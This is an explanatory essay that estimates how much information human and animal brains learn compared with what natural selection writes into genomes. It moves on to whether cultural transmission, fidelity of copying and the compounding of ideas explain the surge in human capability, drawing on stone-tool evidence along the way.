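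The other method, a genetic algorithm, imitates selection. It gave each of 100 networks a single score, copied the best three with random changes to their weights, and repeated this for up to 4,000 generations. This also worked, but took up to 400,000 scorings, about 200 times as many passes through the data as the first method. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the task was tiny and Midler and Vazquez didn't try to make either method as efficient as possible.

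Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, made a similar argument about the brain in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit. He noted that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, so experience would have to set about 100,000 synapses every second. Rewards, punishments and explicit instruction come far too rarely to do that. Hinton concluded that people must learn mostly by predicting or modelling what they perceive, since only the senses supply enough separate constraints.

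His argument shows where enough feedback could come from, but not how much of it the brain uses. Neighbouring parts of an image are largely predictable from one another, so 100,000 errors may contain far fewer than 100,000 bits. Neuroscientists also don't know whether the brain can work out each synapse's share of an error, as gradient descent does for each weight. Some learning, such as finding by trial and error which lever releases food, depends on feedback close to a single number per trial, although an animal can make hundreds of such trials in a day.

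Hinton's arithmetic also assumes that experience must determine every synapse. If Landauer's estimate is roughly right, experience supplies only one bit per 100,000 synapses. Something else must then account for the rest of the wiring, and the genome is the obvious candidate.

### The genomic bottleneck

Many animals can do complicated things almost as soon as they are born. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador cites spiders that hatch ready to hunt and colts that walk within hours. These animals have had too little time to learn such behaviour, so he argues that the wiring behind it must come largely from the genome.

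The genome is far too small to contain a list of that wiring. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so identifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹). Listing 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's full capacity of 6 billion bits, and about 20 million times the 130 to 200 million bits estimated for its constrained sites. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

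A tiny animal's genome has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. At 9 bits per connection, the list would take about 63,000 bits, a small fraction of the 200 million that its genome could hold. A large brain has too many connections to list, so the genome has to specify rules for growing them instead.

The retina shows how short such rules can be. Zheng and Meister point out that the retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that cells connect according to their type wherever they are. A 100-by-100 table of connection strengths between types would have 10,000 entries. At 8 bits per entry, it would need 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, and it could guide the wiring of a retina of any size. A mutation in one gene can therefore change the circuitry in thousands of places at once.

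Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether artificial networks could pass through a similar bottleneck and still work. They gave each unit in a large network a label and trained a much smaller "genomic" network to predict the weight of the connection between any two units from their labels. The small network had too few weights to memorise all of the large network's weights, so it had to find patterns in them. The team then used the small network to build a new copy of the large one and tested the copy before training it.

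The small network could be hundreds of times smaller than the original, or more. In several standard designs, the untrained copies performed nearly as well as the fully trained originals. On harder problems, the copies also learned new tasks and new data sets better. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck removes accidental details and keeps general structure that is useful elsewhere.

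These experiments show that a short set of rules can build a network that already performs a task, though only for the kinds of task tested. They don't show that evolution produces such rules. Midler and Vazquez object that this approach passes learned weights from one generation to the next, as if a weightlifter's children inherited their parent's muscles.

### Inheriting the ability to learn

Learning can still influence the genome indirectly, because selection favours alleles that make a useful skill easier to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

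Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the effect of learning on evolution in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of their organisms had 20 connections, which brought no benefit unless all were set correctly. A random search would find the correct combination about once in a million tries. Genes could fix a connection in the right or wrong position or leave it open for the organism to set by trial and error during its life. Organisms with no wrong connections and a few open ones sometimes found the solution, and those with fewer open ones found it sooner and left more offspring. Genes for correct settings therefore spread through the population, although nothing an organism learned changed its genes.

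Midler and Vazquez applied the same principle to larger networks. Their procedure, which they call evolutionary conditioning, repeats four steps:

1. Train each of 100 networks briefly, for 100 passes through the data.
2. Score each network on how well it performs after that training.
3. Choose parents from the three best networks.
4. Give each child the weights its parent had before training, plus small random changes.

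After 4,000 generations of selection, the networks were no better at the task before training than the initial networks had been, but they learned it faster. They needed an average of 148 passes to reach the target accuracy, while the initial networks needed 1,597.

A second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. The conditioned network kept the pole up for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained one. However, it agreed with successful networks on whether to go left or right more often than chance would predict. Midler and Vazquez read this as a sign of hidden learning, but they did not test on this task whether it made later training faster.

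eLife published the study in August 2026 together with two reviews, before any revision, and its editors called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a control in which networks undergo a little training and some random changes without any selection, to find out how much work selection does. In Midler and Vazquez's procedure, children inherit weights from before training, so training steps can't simply add up over the generations. Even so, the control would help to separate selection from the effect of repeated random changes. The reviewer also thought that selecting for a range of survival tasks would be more realistic than selecting for one.

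The other reviewer said that the method was not new and that earlier work, including Hinton and Nowlan's, had already shown inheritance of starting conditions without inheritance of learning. The reviewer also suspected that the result depended heavily on the settings. The final networks needed 148 passes and every generation was allowed 100, so a slightly larger allowance might have changed the outcome. The speed-up might also have come simply from the networks representing every item very differently from the others, which would make any later sorting task easier.

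Evolving the faster learning also took 40 million passes (4,000 generations of 100 networks, with 100 passes each), and it let a later network learn in about 1,450 fewer passes. This reduces the total number of passes only if a great many learners inherit the result, as in a species. Each child also inherited a full set of weights, so the experiment had no genomic bottleneck. Midler and Vazquez suggest thinking of their weights as coarse connections between brain modules, which a genome could specify, instead of individual synapses.

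### Inherited knowledge that looks learned

If genomes shape how brains learn, some of what people seem to learn comes from inherited rules. Suppose a child hears a new word that could have any of 1,024 meanings. Without prior expectations, the child would need 10 bits of evidence to work out the right one. But children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object instead of one of its parts. If inherited tendencies like this rule out all but 32 meanings, the child needs only 5 bits from experience. Measuring the child's learning with a vocabulary test would still give 10 bits.

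The same tendency helps with every word, so over 40,000 words it would account for 200,000 bits of apparent learning, even if it took only a few bits of DNA to specify. An estimate of what adults know can therefore overstate how much they learned from experience, and the excess can be larger than the number of bits the genome uses to specify such tendencies.

However, rules can't tell a child which words go with which meanings. No genome specifies that English speakers call a certain yellow bird a canary, so the child has to learn such pairings from other people. Even on Mollica and Piantadosi's low estimate, which assumes the child already has every meaning, learning the pairings alone takes about 554,000 bits.

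The estimates, arranged by what they count, are as follows:

| What it counts | Estimate | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all synapses | 200 to 500 trillion bits | 2 to 5 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses (Bartol and colleagues; Samavat and colleagues; Zheng and Meister) |
| Inflow at the cones of one eye | 1.6 billion bits per second | signalling capacity of single cones (Zheng and Meister) |
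| Inflow through one optic nerve | 1 million to 100 million bits per second | number of fibres and their firing rates (*The restless brain*; Zheng and Meister) |
| Information used in a task | about 10 bits per second, with a range of 5 to 50 | typing, reading, games and memory contests (Zheng and Meister) |
| Retention, as a rate | 1 to 2 bits per second | memory tests (Landauer) |
| Retention over a lifetime | about 1 billion bits | the same tests, less forgetting (Landauer) |
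| Retention of one language | 12.5 million bits, with a range of 0.8 to 41 million | sounds, words, meanings and syntax (Mollica and Piantadosi) |

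## How large is the ratio, and is it special to humans?

Depending on the estimates, a person learns between about 20,000 and 50 billion times as many bits as selection writes into the genome in a generation. The table below divides three estimates of learning by three write rates. The learning estimates are Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for one language, Landauer's estimate of long-term memory, and the ten bits per second that people use in tasks such as typing. At that speed, someone awake for 16 hours a day uses about 5.3 billion bits in a 25-year generation.

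Worden allowed a write rate of about one bit per generation for all of a species' traits and, as an illustration, a tenth of a bit for the brain. The 600 bits are the upper limit Hledík and colleagues calculated for weak selection across the whole genome.

| What the person learns | 0.1 bits per generation | 1 bit per generation | 600 bits per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language (12.5 million bits) | 125 million | 12.5 million | 21,000 |
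| Long-term memory (1 billion bits) | 10 billion | 1 billion | 1.7 million |
| Behavioural output over 25 years (5.3 billion bits) | 53 billion | 5.3 billion | 8.8 million |

Estimates of how fast selection writes information into genomes differ by a factor of 6,000, and estimates of how much a brain learns differ by a factor of about 400, so most of the spread in the ratio comes from uncertainty about selection.

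A fair comparison sets what a genome retains against what a brain retains, which rules out behavioural output. Language is retained, but it is only a small part of what a person knows. Long-term memory is the closest match. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits covers about 70 years, so the total over a 25-year generation would be nearer 360 million bits.

Of the write rates, Worden's tenth of a bit has the right scope, since it covers only the brain, but it was not based on a measurement. Hledík and colleagues thought human evolution was unlikely to have reached 600 bits. Allele shifts in ancient DNA from West Eurasia suggest 0.035 to 0.5 bits per generation, and the single-letter differences from chimpanzees allow at most about 5. With a billion bits of memory, those rates give ratios between 200 million and about 30 billion. Both DNA estimates leave out small shifts at many sites, and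 including them would lower the ratio.

### Are these the same kind of bit?

Selection keeps a bit only if it has tended to help its carriers reproduce. Most of what people remember has never been tested this way, and some of it is trivial or false. Counting only useful memories could shrink the ratio a great deal without making it small. If only one remembered bit in a thousand affected how many children someone had, a million bits would remain, compared with one from selection. Someone who learns which of 50 local plants are poisonous gains up to 50 bits that bear on survival.

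The value of a bit may also depend on how many bits there already are. *Information theory and FOOM*, a forum post, considers whether important knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of information or only with its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount. It suggests that in evolution, the effect of information has grown faster than exponentially. If so, a bit in a genome may do far more than a bit in a memory, and the ratio of bits overstates the ratio of effects. But one argument for the logarithm is that large stores of information contain a lot of repetition. That argument may apply less to Landauer's estimate, because he tested what people could tell apart, which leaves out much of the repetition.

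Another difficulty is that the ratio compares a population's write rate with one person's memory, most of which the neighbours share. A million copies of an allele count as one piece of information, so the English known by a million speakers should also count once. Counting shared knowledge once doesn't lower the ratio, because a population knows at least as much as any one of its members. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a billion bits of memory, 1% of which are unique to that person. Together they know about 101 billion bits, a hundred times as much as any one of them.

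Repetition over time matters more, because each generation has to learn its language from scratch, whereas a bit that selection has written usually stays in the genome. If we count only what no earlier generation knew, the total for learning is much smaller. A language that gained 1,000 words per generation, at about 300 bits of meaning each, would add 300,000 bits instead of 12.5 million.

Selection also has to repeat work, because it must remove new mutations in every generation. About 6 of a child's nearly 80 new mutations fall in constrained DNA. Specifying one of these takes about 30 bits, enough to pick out one of roughly 500 million positions (counting both copies of the genome) and one of three wrong letters. Mutation therefore scrambles at most about 200 bits of constrained sequence per child, which selection has to offset. If we count upkeep on both sides, the ratio is a billion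 bits of learning to about 200 bits of selection, or 5 million to one.

Learning also depends on inherited rules that selection produced. A kitten that grows up hearing English never learns to speak it, so the child's genome contributes to the child's 12.5 million bits, though it is hard to say how much. Worden's upper limit for the design of an animal brain is 10 million bits, only 1% of Landauer's billion. Subtracting that limit from Landauer's figure would not correct for inherited rules, because a short rule can save bits on every word. Even if inherited rules supplied nine tenths of what people appear to learn, the ratio would fall only tenfold.

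### Sagan's reptile and Hawking's library

In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that brains overtook genes in information long before humans existed. He imagined the first organism with "more information in its brains than in its genes" as an early reptile of the Carboniferous period (quoted on Quotewise, a collection of quotations). Athenarium's *Our bargain with nature*, a summary of the book, dates the early reptiles to about 315 million years ago. Sagan described much of the history of life since then as the gradual and still incomplete dominance of brains over genes.

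His figure for genes was too high. In the passage quoted on the site Creatosaurus, he said a human chromosome has five billion nucleotide pairs and multiplied by four, for the four kinds of nucleotide, to get 20 billion bits. A reader whose notes appear on IIT Kanpur's *The Dragons of Eden* page objected that the answer should be 10 billion. That is correct for five billion pairs, but the whole human genome can hold only 6 billion bits. With these corrections, a brain needs less information to overtake a genome.

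Sagan concluded that if survival requires more than some tens of billions of bits, something other than DNA must supply them, because genetic systems develop so slowly. He wrote, in a line reproduced on organism.earth, that we "slowly invented brains" when our genes could not store everything we needed to survive. Lack of room seems a weaker explanation than slow genetic change, because the constrained part of the human genome holds an estimated 130 to 200 million bits, only 2% or 3% of the genome's capacity. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, which draw on Sagan's book, instead cite mutation, which limits how much information a genome can preserve. Even a perfectly copied genome could not record where to find water this year, because selection takes many generations to change it.

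Sagan's small reptile could easily have passed his test if we compare storage capacities, and some earlier animals may have too. If a synapse stores 2 bits, a brain needs 3 billion synapses to match a genome that can hold 6 billion bits. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, roughly the human average, that takes 3 million neurons, far fewer than a mouse has. The answer could differ if we counted what the reptile learned, which this calculation doesn't measure.

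In *Life in the Universe*, Stephen Hawking (1996) estimated that the human genome probably contains about 100 million bits of useful information, since much of it is redundant or inactive. He put a paperback novel at 2 million bits, so the useful information in our DNA would fill 50 novels. A major national library with 5 million books would hold 10 trillion bits, or 100,000 times as much.

Hawking estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by only a few million bits in the several million years since our ancestors diverged from other apes, or about one bit a year. That is about 25 bits in a 25-year generation, roughly five times the ceiling set by the single-letter differences from chimpanzees. He compared his yearly figure with the 50,000 or so new books published in English each year, which contained on the order of 100 billion bits.

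Hawking's comparison avoids some of the problems with individual memory because it counts only newly published books, and counts each one once however many people read it. But new books repeat a great deal from old ones, and Hawking called the great majority of their information garbage. After allowing for that, he thought useful information could still accumulate millions, if not billions, of times faster in books than in DNA.

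His figure of 2 million bits per novel also looks like a count of raw letters, since it corresponds to about 400,000 letters at 5 bits each, a common convention that xenology.info also uses. At one bit per character, the rate used for the typist, a novel contains 400,000 bits and a year's new books contain 20 billion.

Hawking placed the change much later than Sagan did, in the last ten thousand years or so, when people began to hand down large amounts of information outside their DNA. He called this the external transmission phase of evolution and said that biological evolution had caused no detectable change in human DNA in that time. Ancient DNA has since shown changes at hundreds of places in the genome, but they amount to only an estimated 14 to 215 bits.

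The two dates are compatible because Sagan asked when one animal's brain could hold more information than its genome, while Hawking asked when a species began to pass on more information outside its genome than within it.

### Chimpanzees, elephants and mice

Neither comparison shows how much other animals learn in a generation relative to what selection writes into their genomes, but we can roughly estimate their learning by scaling Landauer's figure for humans. The estimate assumes that the information an animal retains is proportional to its number of neurons and the length of its generation. A person retains about 360 million bits in 25 years, so a chimpanzee, which has a third as many neurons, would retain about 120 million in the same time.

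| Animal | Neurons | Length of a generation | Bits retained in a generation | Ratio at 600 bits per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 25 years | 360 million | 600,000 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 25 years | 120 million | 200,000 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 25 years | 1.1 billion | 1.8 million |
| House mouse | 70 million | 6 months | 6,000 | 10 |

If natural selection writes one bit per generation, the ratio equals the number of bits the brain retains. The neuron counts are approximate, and the generation lengths are round figures.

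The elephant's lead over humans is probably misleading. About 98% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that mainly coordinates movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and memory, has about a third as many neurons as ours. Scaling by cortical neurons instead gives the elephant about 125 million bits, close to the chimpanzee's figure.

Scaling by neuron count makes most sense for chimpanzees, if Worden is right that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in having more circuits, with few new kinds. It probably still overestimates how much chimpanzees learn, since people learn a great deal through speech and reading. But even if a chimpanzee learned only a tenth of the estimate, it would retain 12 million bits in a generation, 12 million times as much as selection would write into the genome at one bit per generation.

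The mouse is the hardest case. Its 6,000 bits work out to about 33 a day. A route with ten left-or-right turns contains ten bits, so that is like learning about three such routes a day. This seems possible for a young animal exploring a barn, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

Selection may also write more bits per generation in mice than in humans. If a pair has 30 young over its lifetime, Worden's limit is log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits per generation, which reduces the mouse's ratio to about 1,500. Hledík and colleagues' ceiling rises in proportion to population size. If the effective population of mice were ten times that of humans, selection could in principle write 6,000 bits per generation, as much as the mouse learns. The mouse's ratio is therefore large only if selection runs far below that ceiling, as it probably did in humans.

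We can also use these estimates to repeat Sagan's test with retention instead of capacity. By the age of 25, a person would remember two or three times as much as the constrained part of the genome holds. A chimpanzee would remember about as much as its genome holds, if its constrained DNA is similar to ours. The mouse's 6,000 bits would be a tiny fraction of what its genome holds, and Sagan's reptile would probably have been closer to the mouse than to the chimpanzee. By this measure, brains came to hold more than genomes only in large, long-lived animals, and far more recently than Sagan thought.

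The ratio of rates became large much earlier, because an animal doesn't have to learn much to outpace selection. If it remembers which of 1,000 places has food, it has learned about ten bits, ten times what selection writes into the genome at one bit per generation.

On these estimates, the ratios for humans and chimpanzees are within about a factor of three of each other, so their common ancestor, which lived several million years ago, probably had a ratio of the same order of magnitude. The common ancestor of humans and mice, which lived roughly 90 million years ago, may well have had a ratio in the thousands.

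The human surge is much more recent. The people who made stone tools 100,000 years ago had basically the same brains as people today, so by the age of 25 they would have learned about as much as we do. As far as anyone knows, selection wrote to their genomes no faster than it does now, so their ratio was already close to ours.

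## Did the ratio make human capability outrun selection?

The ratio alone cannot have started the surge in human capability, because it was already large in our ancestors long before the surge began. Something else must have changed, and writers who compare evolution with AI disagree about what. Candidates include the generality of human learning, its speed, and the preservation of knowledge, which let each generation start near where the last one stopped.

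These explanations can all be partly true, but they give the ratio different roles. If learning faster than selection were enough, chimpanzee capability should have surged too. The ratio may instead have determined how much humans could gain once they began to keep what they learned across generations.

### A general learner

Soares supports the view that a general learner is what matters by pointing out that humans reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. That skill must therefore have come from a more general ability that had evolved for other reasons.

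Soares explains this with what he calls an attractor well. The same habits of accurate thinking help with very different problems, much as the same rules of arithmetic hold for apples, arrows and days. Selection for tracking prey or judging rivals would therefore favor abilities that also work on engines, even though selection has no foresight. Soares argues that humans sharply changed the trend in what animals can do, citing airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, where people with machines far outperform every other animal.

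He is right that selection did not write modern engineering into our genes. The 14 to 215 bits estimated from ancient DNA for the last 10,000 years could specify very little of a rocket. But his examples came long after the species appeared. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and people have flown aeroplanes for little more than 120 years, so for over 99.9% of its history the species had its general learner but no aeroplanes.

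Soares mentions the argument that human power came from the invention of culture, but he chose not to debate it in that post. Even if culture was the source, a general learner may still have been necessary. Chimpanzees also learn vastly more in a generation than selection writes into their genomes, yet they have built nothing comparable to what humans have, so some difference between human and chimpanzee brains probably matters too.

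### Two updates a second

In 2023 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argued that human capability surged because people began to pass on what they learned. What an animal learns is otherwise lost when it dies, so a species that saved even a little of it would advance far faster than its genes could change. Humans saved it through culture, which gave each generation better material to learn from.

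Pope estimated the size of the sliver as follows:

1. A brain makes at least two updates (small changes to what it has learned) per second.
2. A generation of 20 years contains about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time.
3. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters humanity's lasting stock. That leaves about 120,000 updates.
4. Selection makes one update in the same 20 years, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

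The ratio counts updates, which differ in size, so it is a poor measure of how much information selection and learning each store. A brain may change constantly without learning anything that lasts. Counting a whole generation of selection as one update is also arbitrary, because selection can shift allele frequencies at thousands of places in the genome at once.

The calculation is easy to redo in bits. If a person learns a billion bits and one part in 10,000 survives, culture gains 100,000 bits per generation. Its lead over selection then depends on the write rate:

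| Write rate, in bits per generation | Basis for the write rate | How many times faster culture is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 to 0.5 | allele shifts in ancient DNA | 200,000 to 2.9 million |
| 1 | the traditional limit | 100,000 |
| 5 | ceiling from single-letter differences from chimpanzees | 20,000 |
| 600 | theoretical ceiling for weak selection | about 170 |

One bit per generation gives Pope's figure, but only because 1.2 billion updates happen to be close to a billion bits. If we count only the 360 million bits that a person retains in 25 years, the last row falls from 170 to 60. That would still be a large gain in speed, though much smaller than 100,000.

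The share that survives matters as much as the write rate, and the figure of one part in 10,000 is an assumption. If one bit in ten million lasted, culture would gain 100 bits per generation, and selection at its theoretical ceiling would be six times faster. But the calculation covers only one brain. A thousand people who learn different things have more to contribute than one person, so a community could keep a smaller share of what each person learns and gain as much.

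*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared rates of change in the archaeological record with rates of biological evolution. Both look faster when researchers measure them over shorter intervals, which partly explains why recent culture seems to change so quickly. After allowing for this, cultural change was still significantly faster. The result supports the direction of Pope's claim but provides little evidence about its size, because the paper measured visible change, not information.

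### Learning that other animals already pass on

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, objected to the biology in Pope's argument. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. The young imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers inherit dams. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) cites a count of 39 chimpanzee traditions, including tool use and grooming habits, that are common in some populations and absent from others for no obvious ecological reason.

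Brains also seem well equipped for copying. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same. Kulveit took this as a sign that a monkey could learn a great deal by watching. He found it suspicious that evolution had gone so long without increasing how much animals learn from one another, if the gain would have been so large and the means already existed.

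Pope replied that these channels already carry about as much as they can. They give every generation the same head start over what its genes alone would provide, but they don't increase the rate at which useful information accumulates. But the amount that human culture carried kept growing, so the speed of learning could add to that rate.

Kulveit did not accept that the channels were full. He thought monkeys could learn far more from one another than they do, and that they don't because the extra learning would benefit them less than other improvements that took the same resources. A simple model shows that Pope's fixed height does not require a full channel.

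### What a small loss does

Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the stock of knowledge it inherits and adds *c* bits of its own. If the stock in one generation is *S*, the next generation has

*rS* + *c*.

The stock stops growing when the amount lost, (1 − *r*)*S*, equals the amount added. This happens when *S* reaches *c*/(1 − *r*). The table uses the 100,000 bits from Pope's calculation as *c* and starts with no stock at all:

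| Share kept, *r* | Level at which the stock settles | Generations to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200,000 bits | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 million bits | 7 |
| 0.99 | 10 million bits | 69 |
| 0.999 | 100 million bits | 693 |
| 1 | never settles, and gains 100,000 bits every generation | – |

If each generation loses any of its stock of knowledge, the stock eventually levels off. A species that learns twice as fast levels off at twice the amount, but forgetting matters more in practice because small differences in *r* have large effects. Cutting the loss from 10% to 1% per generation raises the final level tenfold. A community that adds 100,000 bits per generation must lose no more than 0.8% of its stock each time to hold 12.5 million bits, the amount an English speaker knows about English.

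The same formula applies to genes if we treat copying errors as the loss. At the human mutation rate, *r* is about 0.999999988. Selection that wrote only one bit per generation would then level off at about 80 million bits, close to the 69 million that Hledík and colleagues calculated for strong selection. That is eight times the level reached by a culture that gains 100,000 bits per generation and loses 1% of what it holds, though the genome would need tens of millions of generations to reach its limit. A species can therefore learn much faster than selection writes and still hold most of its lasting information in its genes.

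This is why a large ratio could have existed in apes for millions of years with little effect. It also supports Pope's distinction between height and slope, and answers Kulveit's doubt about full channels. A monkey species whose members could learn ten times more by watching would still not keep growing more capable over generations if it went on forgetting what they learned.

The last row of the table is less realistic, because no community keeps everything. *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, a model of early hunting populations, also multiplies the existing stock by a rate of loss. Causes of loss include poor communication, weak language skills and the deaths of innovators. New ideas arrive at random, more often in denser populations.

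If some loss is unavoidable, unlimited growth requires additions that increase with the amount already accumulated. *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) starts from historical records in which the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries grew exponentially. In its models, transmission alone could not produce such growth, which occurred only if existing culture made people more creative. For example, a potter who knows how to build a kiln can try to smelt copper in it.

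We can add this to the model by letting each inherited bit lead to *g* new ones on average. The next generation's stock is then (*r* + *g*)*S* + *c*, which compounds whenever *r* + *g* is more than 1. If a community loses 2% of its stock per generation and existing knowledge generates another 1%, the stock settles at 10 million bits. If existing knowledge generates 3% instead, the stock has no ceiling and eventually doubles about every 70 generations, or 1,700 years. A modest change in how people use what they know can therefore turn a stock that levels off into one that keeps growing, even if nobody learns any faster.

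Compounding also has limits. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* modified an earlier model, in which culture grew steadily forever, by making more complex knowledge harder to learn. Culture then levelled off, because each generation had so much to master that it could not add more. Someone who learns a billion bits in a lifetime can't hold two billion bits of culture. If a community added 100,000 bits per generation and lost none, it would reach a billion after 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years. Beyond that, people have to specialise or write things down.

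### How faithful does copying have to be?

Lewis and Laland simulated a whole group's culture to test the effect of losing skills. Each group started with two of the ten simple skills it could invent from scratch. At every step, it invented another of the ten, combined two skills it already had, modified one or lost one. Less useful skills tended to disappear sooner. Losses made up between 20% and 70% of the steps, and each run lasted 5,000 steps.

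The model used loss as a stand-in for poor copying, since an earlier model had found that a skill's lifespan rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of the steps, and it became much richer when their share fell to 40%. Differences in loss explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how many skills a group had and how complex and useful they were. Combination explained 30%, and invention from scratch had no significant effect.

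The threshold of one half comes largely from the simulation's design. Each step either adds or removes a skill, so a group that loses skills in more than half of the steps must end up with fewer. The stronger result is that loss remained the most important factor in further simulations where all four rates varied independently.

Low loss was not enough for runaway growth. Lewis and Laland compared two settings with the same 40% loss rate, assuming that a group with more skills also goes through more steps in the same time. When groups relied mainly on invention from scratch, the number of skills levelled off. When they mainly modified and combined existing skills, it grew exponentially. The settings differ in the small model's *g*, not in *r*, which supports Enquist and colleagues' conclusion that culture has to increase creativity.

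How close real species come to any of these thresholds is unknown. Lewis and Laland found no data on how accurately any species typically copies. Laboratory studies indirectly support the role of fidelity. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* covers experiments in which chains of people passed on paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets, each person trying to improve on the last. Improvements accumulated more often when people could teach or talk, and in groups that were larger or only partly connected. The volunteers had modern human brains and had grown up with language, so we can't tell from these experiments what a chimpanzee would gain from better copying.

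Better copying could also have been hard for selection to produce, even if it would eventually have become useful, because an animal that copies perfectly gains little if its neighbours know nothing worth copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulated the evolution of brains and social learning. Once copying was more than 85% accurate, populations that already learned socially evolved larger brains and came to depend on social learning under a wide range of conditions. Populations whose members mostly learned alone, the more plausible starting point, needed nearly 100% accuracy. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) similarly suggests that strict conditions for accurate copying could explain why social learning is common but cumulative culture is rare.

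This is a better answer to Kulveit's puzzle than saturation. Selection can fail to reach a gain because every small step toward it reduces fitness. Enquist and colleagues suggest one way around this. If individuals first became more inventive for other reasons, there would have been enough worth copying for selection to favour copying.

### A wider channel or a new kind of search

Kulveit himself gives less weight to the amount that parents pass to children. He thinks the important event was that ideas began to evolve. An idea spreads if each holder passes it on to more than one other person on average, and dies out if the average is fewer than one. People also change ideas as they copy them. Once enough ideas spread this way, a second evolutionary search was running on human brains, much faster than the genetic one. It ran on many brains at once and did not end when any one of them died.

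That search found advantages that already existed. Fire reduced the energy people spent on digestion, language made communication more precise, and trade let people specialise. Kulveit compares the change to plugging modems into an old telephone line. The wires could always carry more than voice calls used, and a better code at both ends let people use that capacity. He also points out that people have taught sign language to apes, so ape brains must have had some unused capacity, although scholars dispute how much language the apes acquired.

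He sharpens the contrast by imagining a world in which anyone who repeats one particular 128-bit string gains a 50% fitness advantage. Every ape there already has room for 128 bits but lacks the string, so widening the channel would not help. When one of them stumbles on it, an abrupt change begins that no one would have predicted from a gradual increase in memory or copying.

Steven Byrnes makes a related criticism in *Sharp left turn discourse*. He says progress needs a supply of new ideas that people pass on, a way of picking out the good ones, and the ability to keep building on those. In his view, Pope discusses the first at length and leaves out the other two. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had passed them any new information, because they would have judged for themselves which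 of their ideas made sense.

In the small model, Pope's account is mainly about raising *r*, because a wider channel helps a community lose less of what it has. Kulveit and Byrnes are mainly talking about *g*, since testing and recombining ideas helps the existing stock produce new ones. The compounding model needs both, and Lewis and Laland's simulations suggest that neither is enough by itself.

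In a later exchange, Pope said that sudden progress required an unused reserve of learning but that other conditions also had to hold. This claim is easier to defend than his original argument but predicts less. Kulveit asked whether the energy stored in wood would count as such a reserve. If it does, almost any sudden advance has one, and the huge gap between the speeds of brains and genes is no longer a special case.

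Comparing living humans and chimpanzees can't show whether children's talent for learning from adults came before the surge in human capability. Human children learn far more from others than young chimpanzees do, but selection has had some 10,000 generations to adapt children to a world full of culture, so their talent may be a result of the surge as much as its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much less dangerous than wolves, but that doesn't mean their wild ancestors were unusually harmless. Evidence about the order of events has to come from fossils and archaeological remains.

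### Three million years of stone tools

The oldest long-lived tool tradition, the Oldowan, consists mostly of sharp flakes struck from stones. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the dates of known sites that the Oldowan began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) asked when tools became too complex for people to make without building on what earlier generations had learned.

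They counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. For comparison they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones that inexperienced people had flaked, and stones flaked at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the following ranges:

| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
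| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| after 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The first range falls within that of the comparison tools, and the second barely exceeds it. The tools were not significantly more complex than the team would expect without cumulative culture until about 600,000 years ago.

These figures are hard to reconcile with steady accumulation at Pope's rate. The middle period lasted 1.2 million years, or about 48,000 generations, and the longest tool sequence grew by one step in that time. If each generation had added 100,000 bits and lost none, the stock would have grown by 4.8 billion bits, several times what one person can remember.

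A flat record could mean that early toolmakers lost knowledge as fast as they gained it, or that they copied it faithfully without adding anything. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people ever lost the skill. That appears to favour faithful copying with little invention, in which case better transmission would have helped them little. But inexperienced people can make fairly simple tools without anyone to copy, so some groups may have lost the skill and reinvented it without leaving a noticeable gap in the record.

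The stone record also preserves only part of a culture. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, cite research on present-day African foragers showing that people with fully modern behaviour can leave few lasting traces of their symbols. Songs, plant lore and wooden tools may have accumulated while stone flakes stayed the same. These losses make early culture look more static than it was, although a great deal would have to be missing for the total to reach billions of bits.

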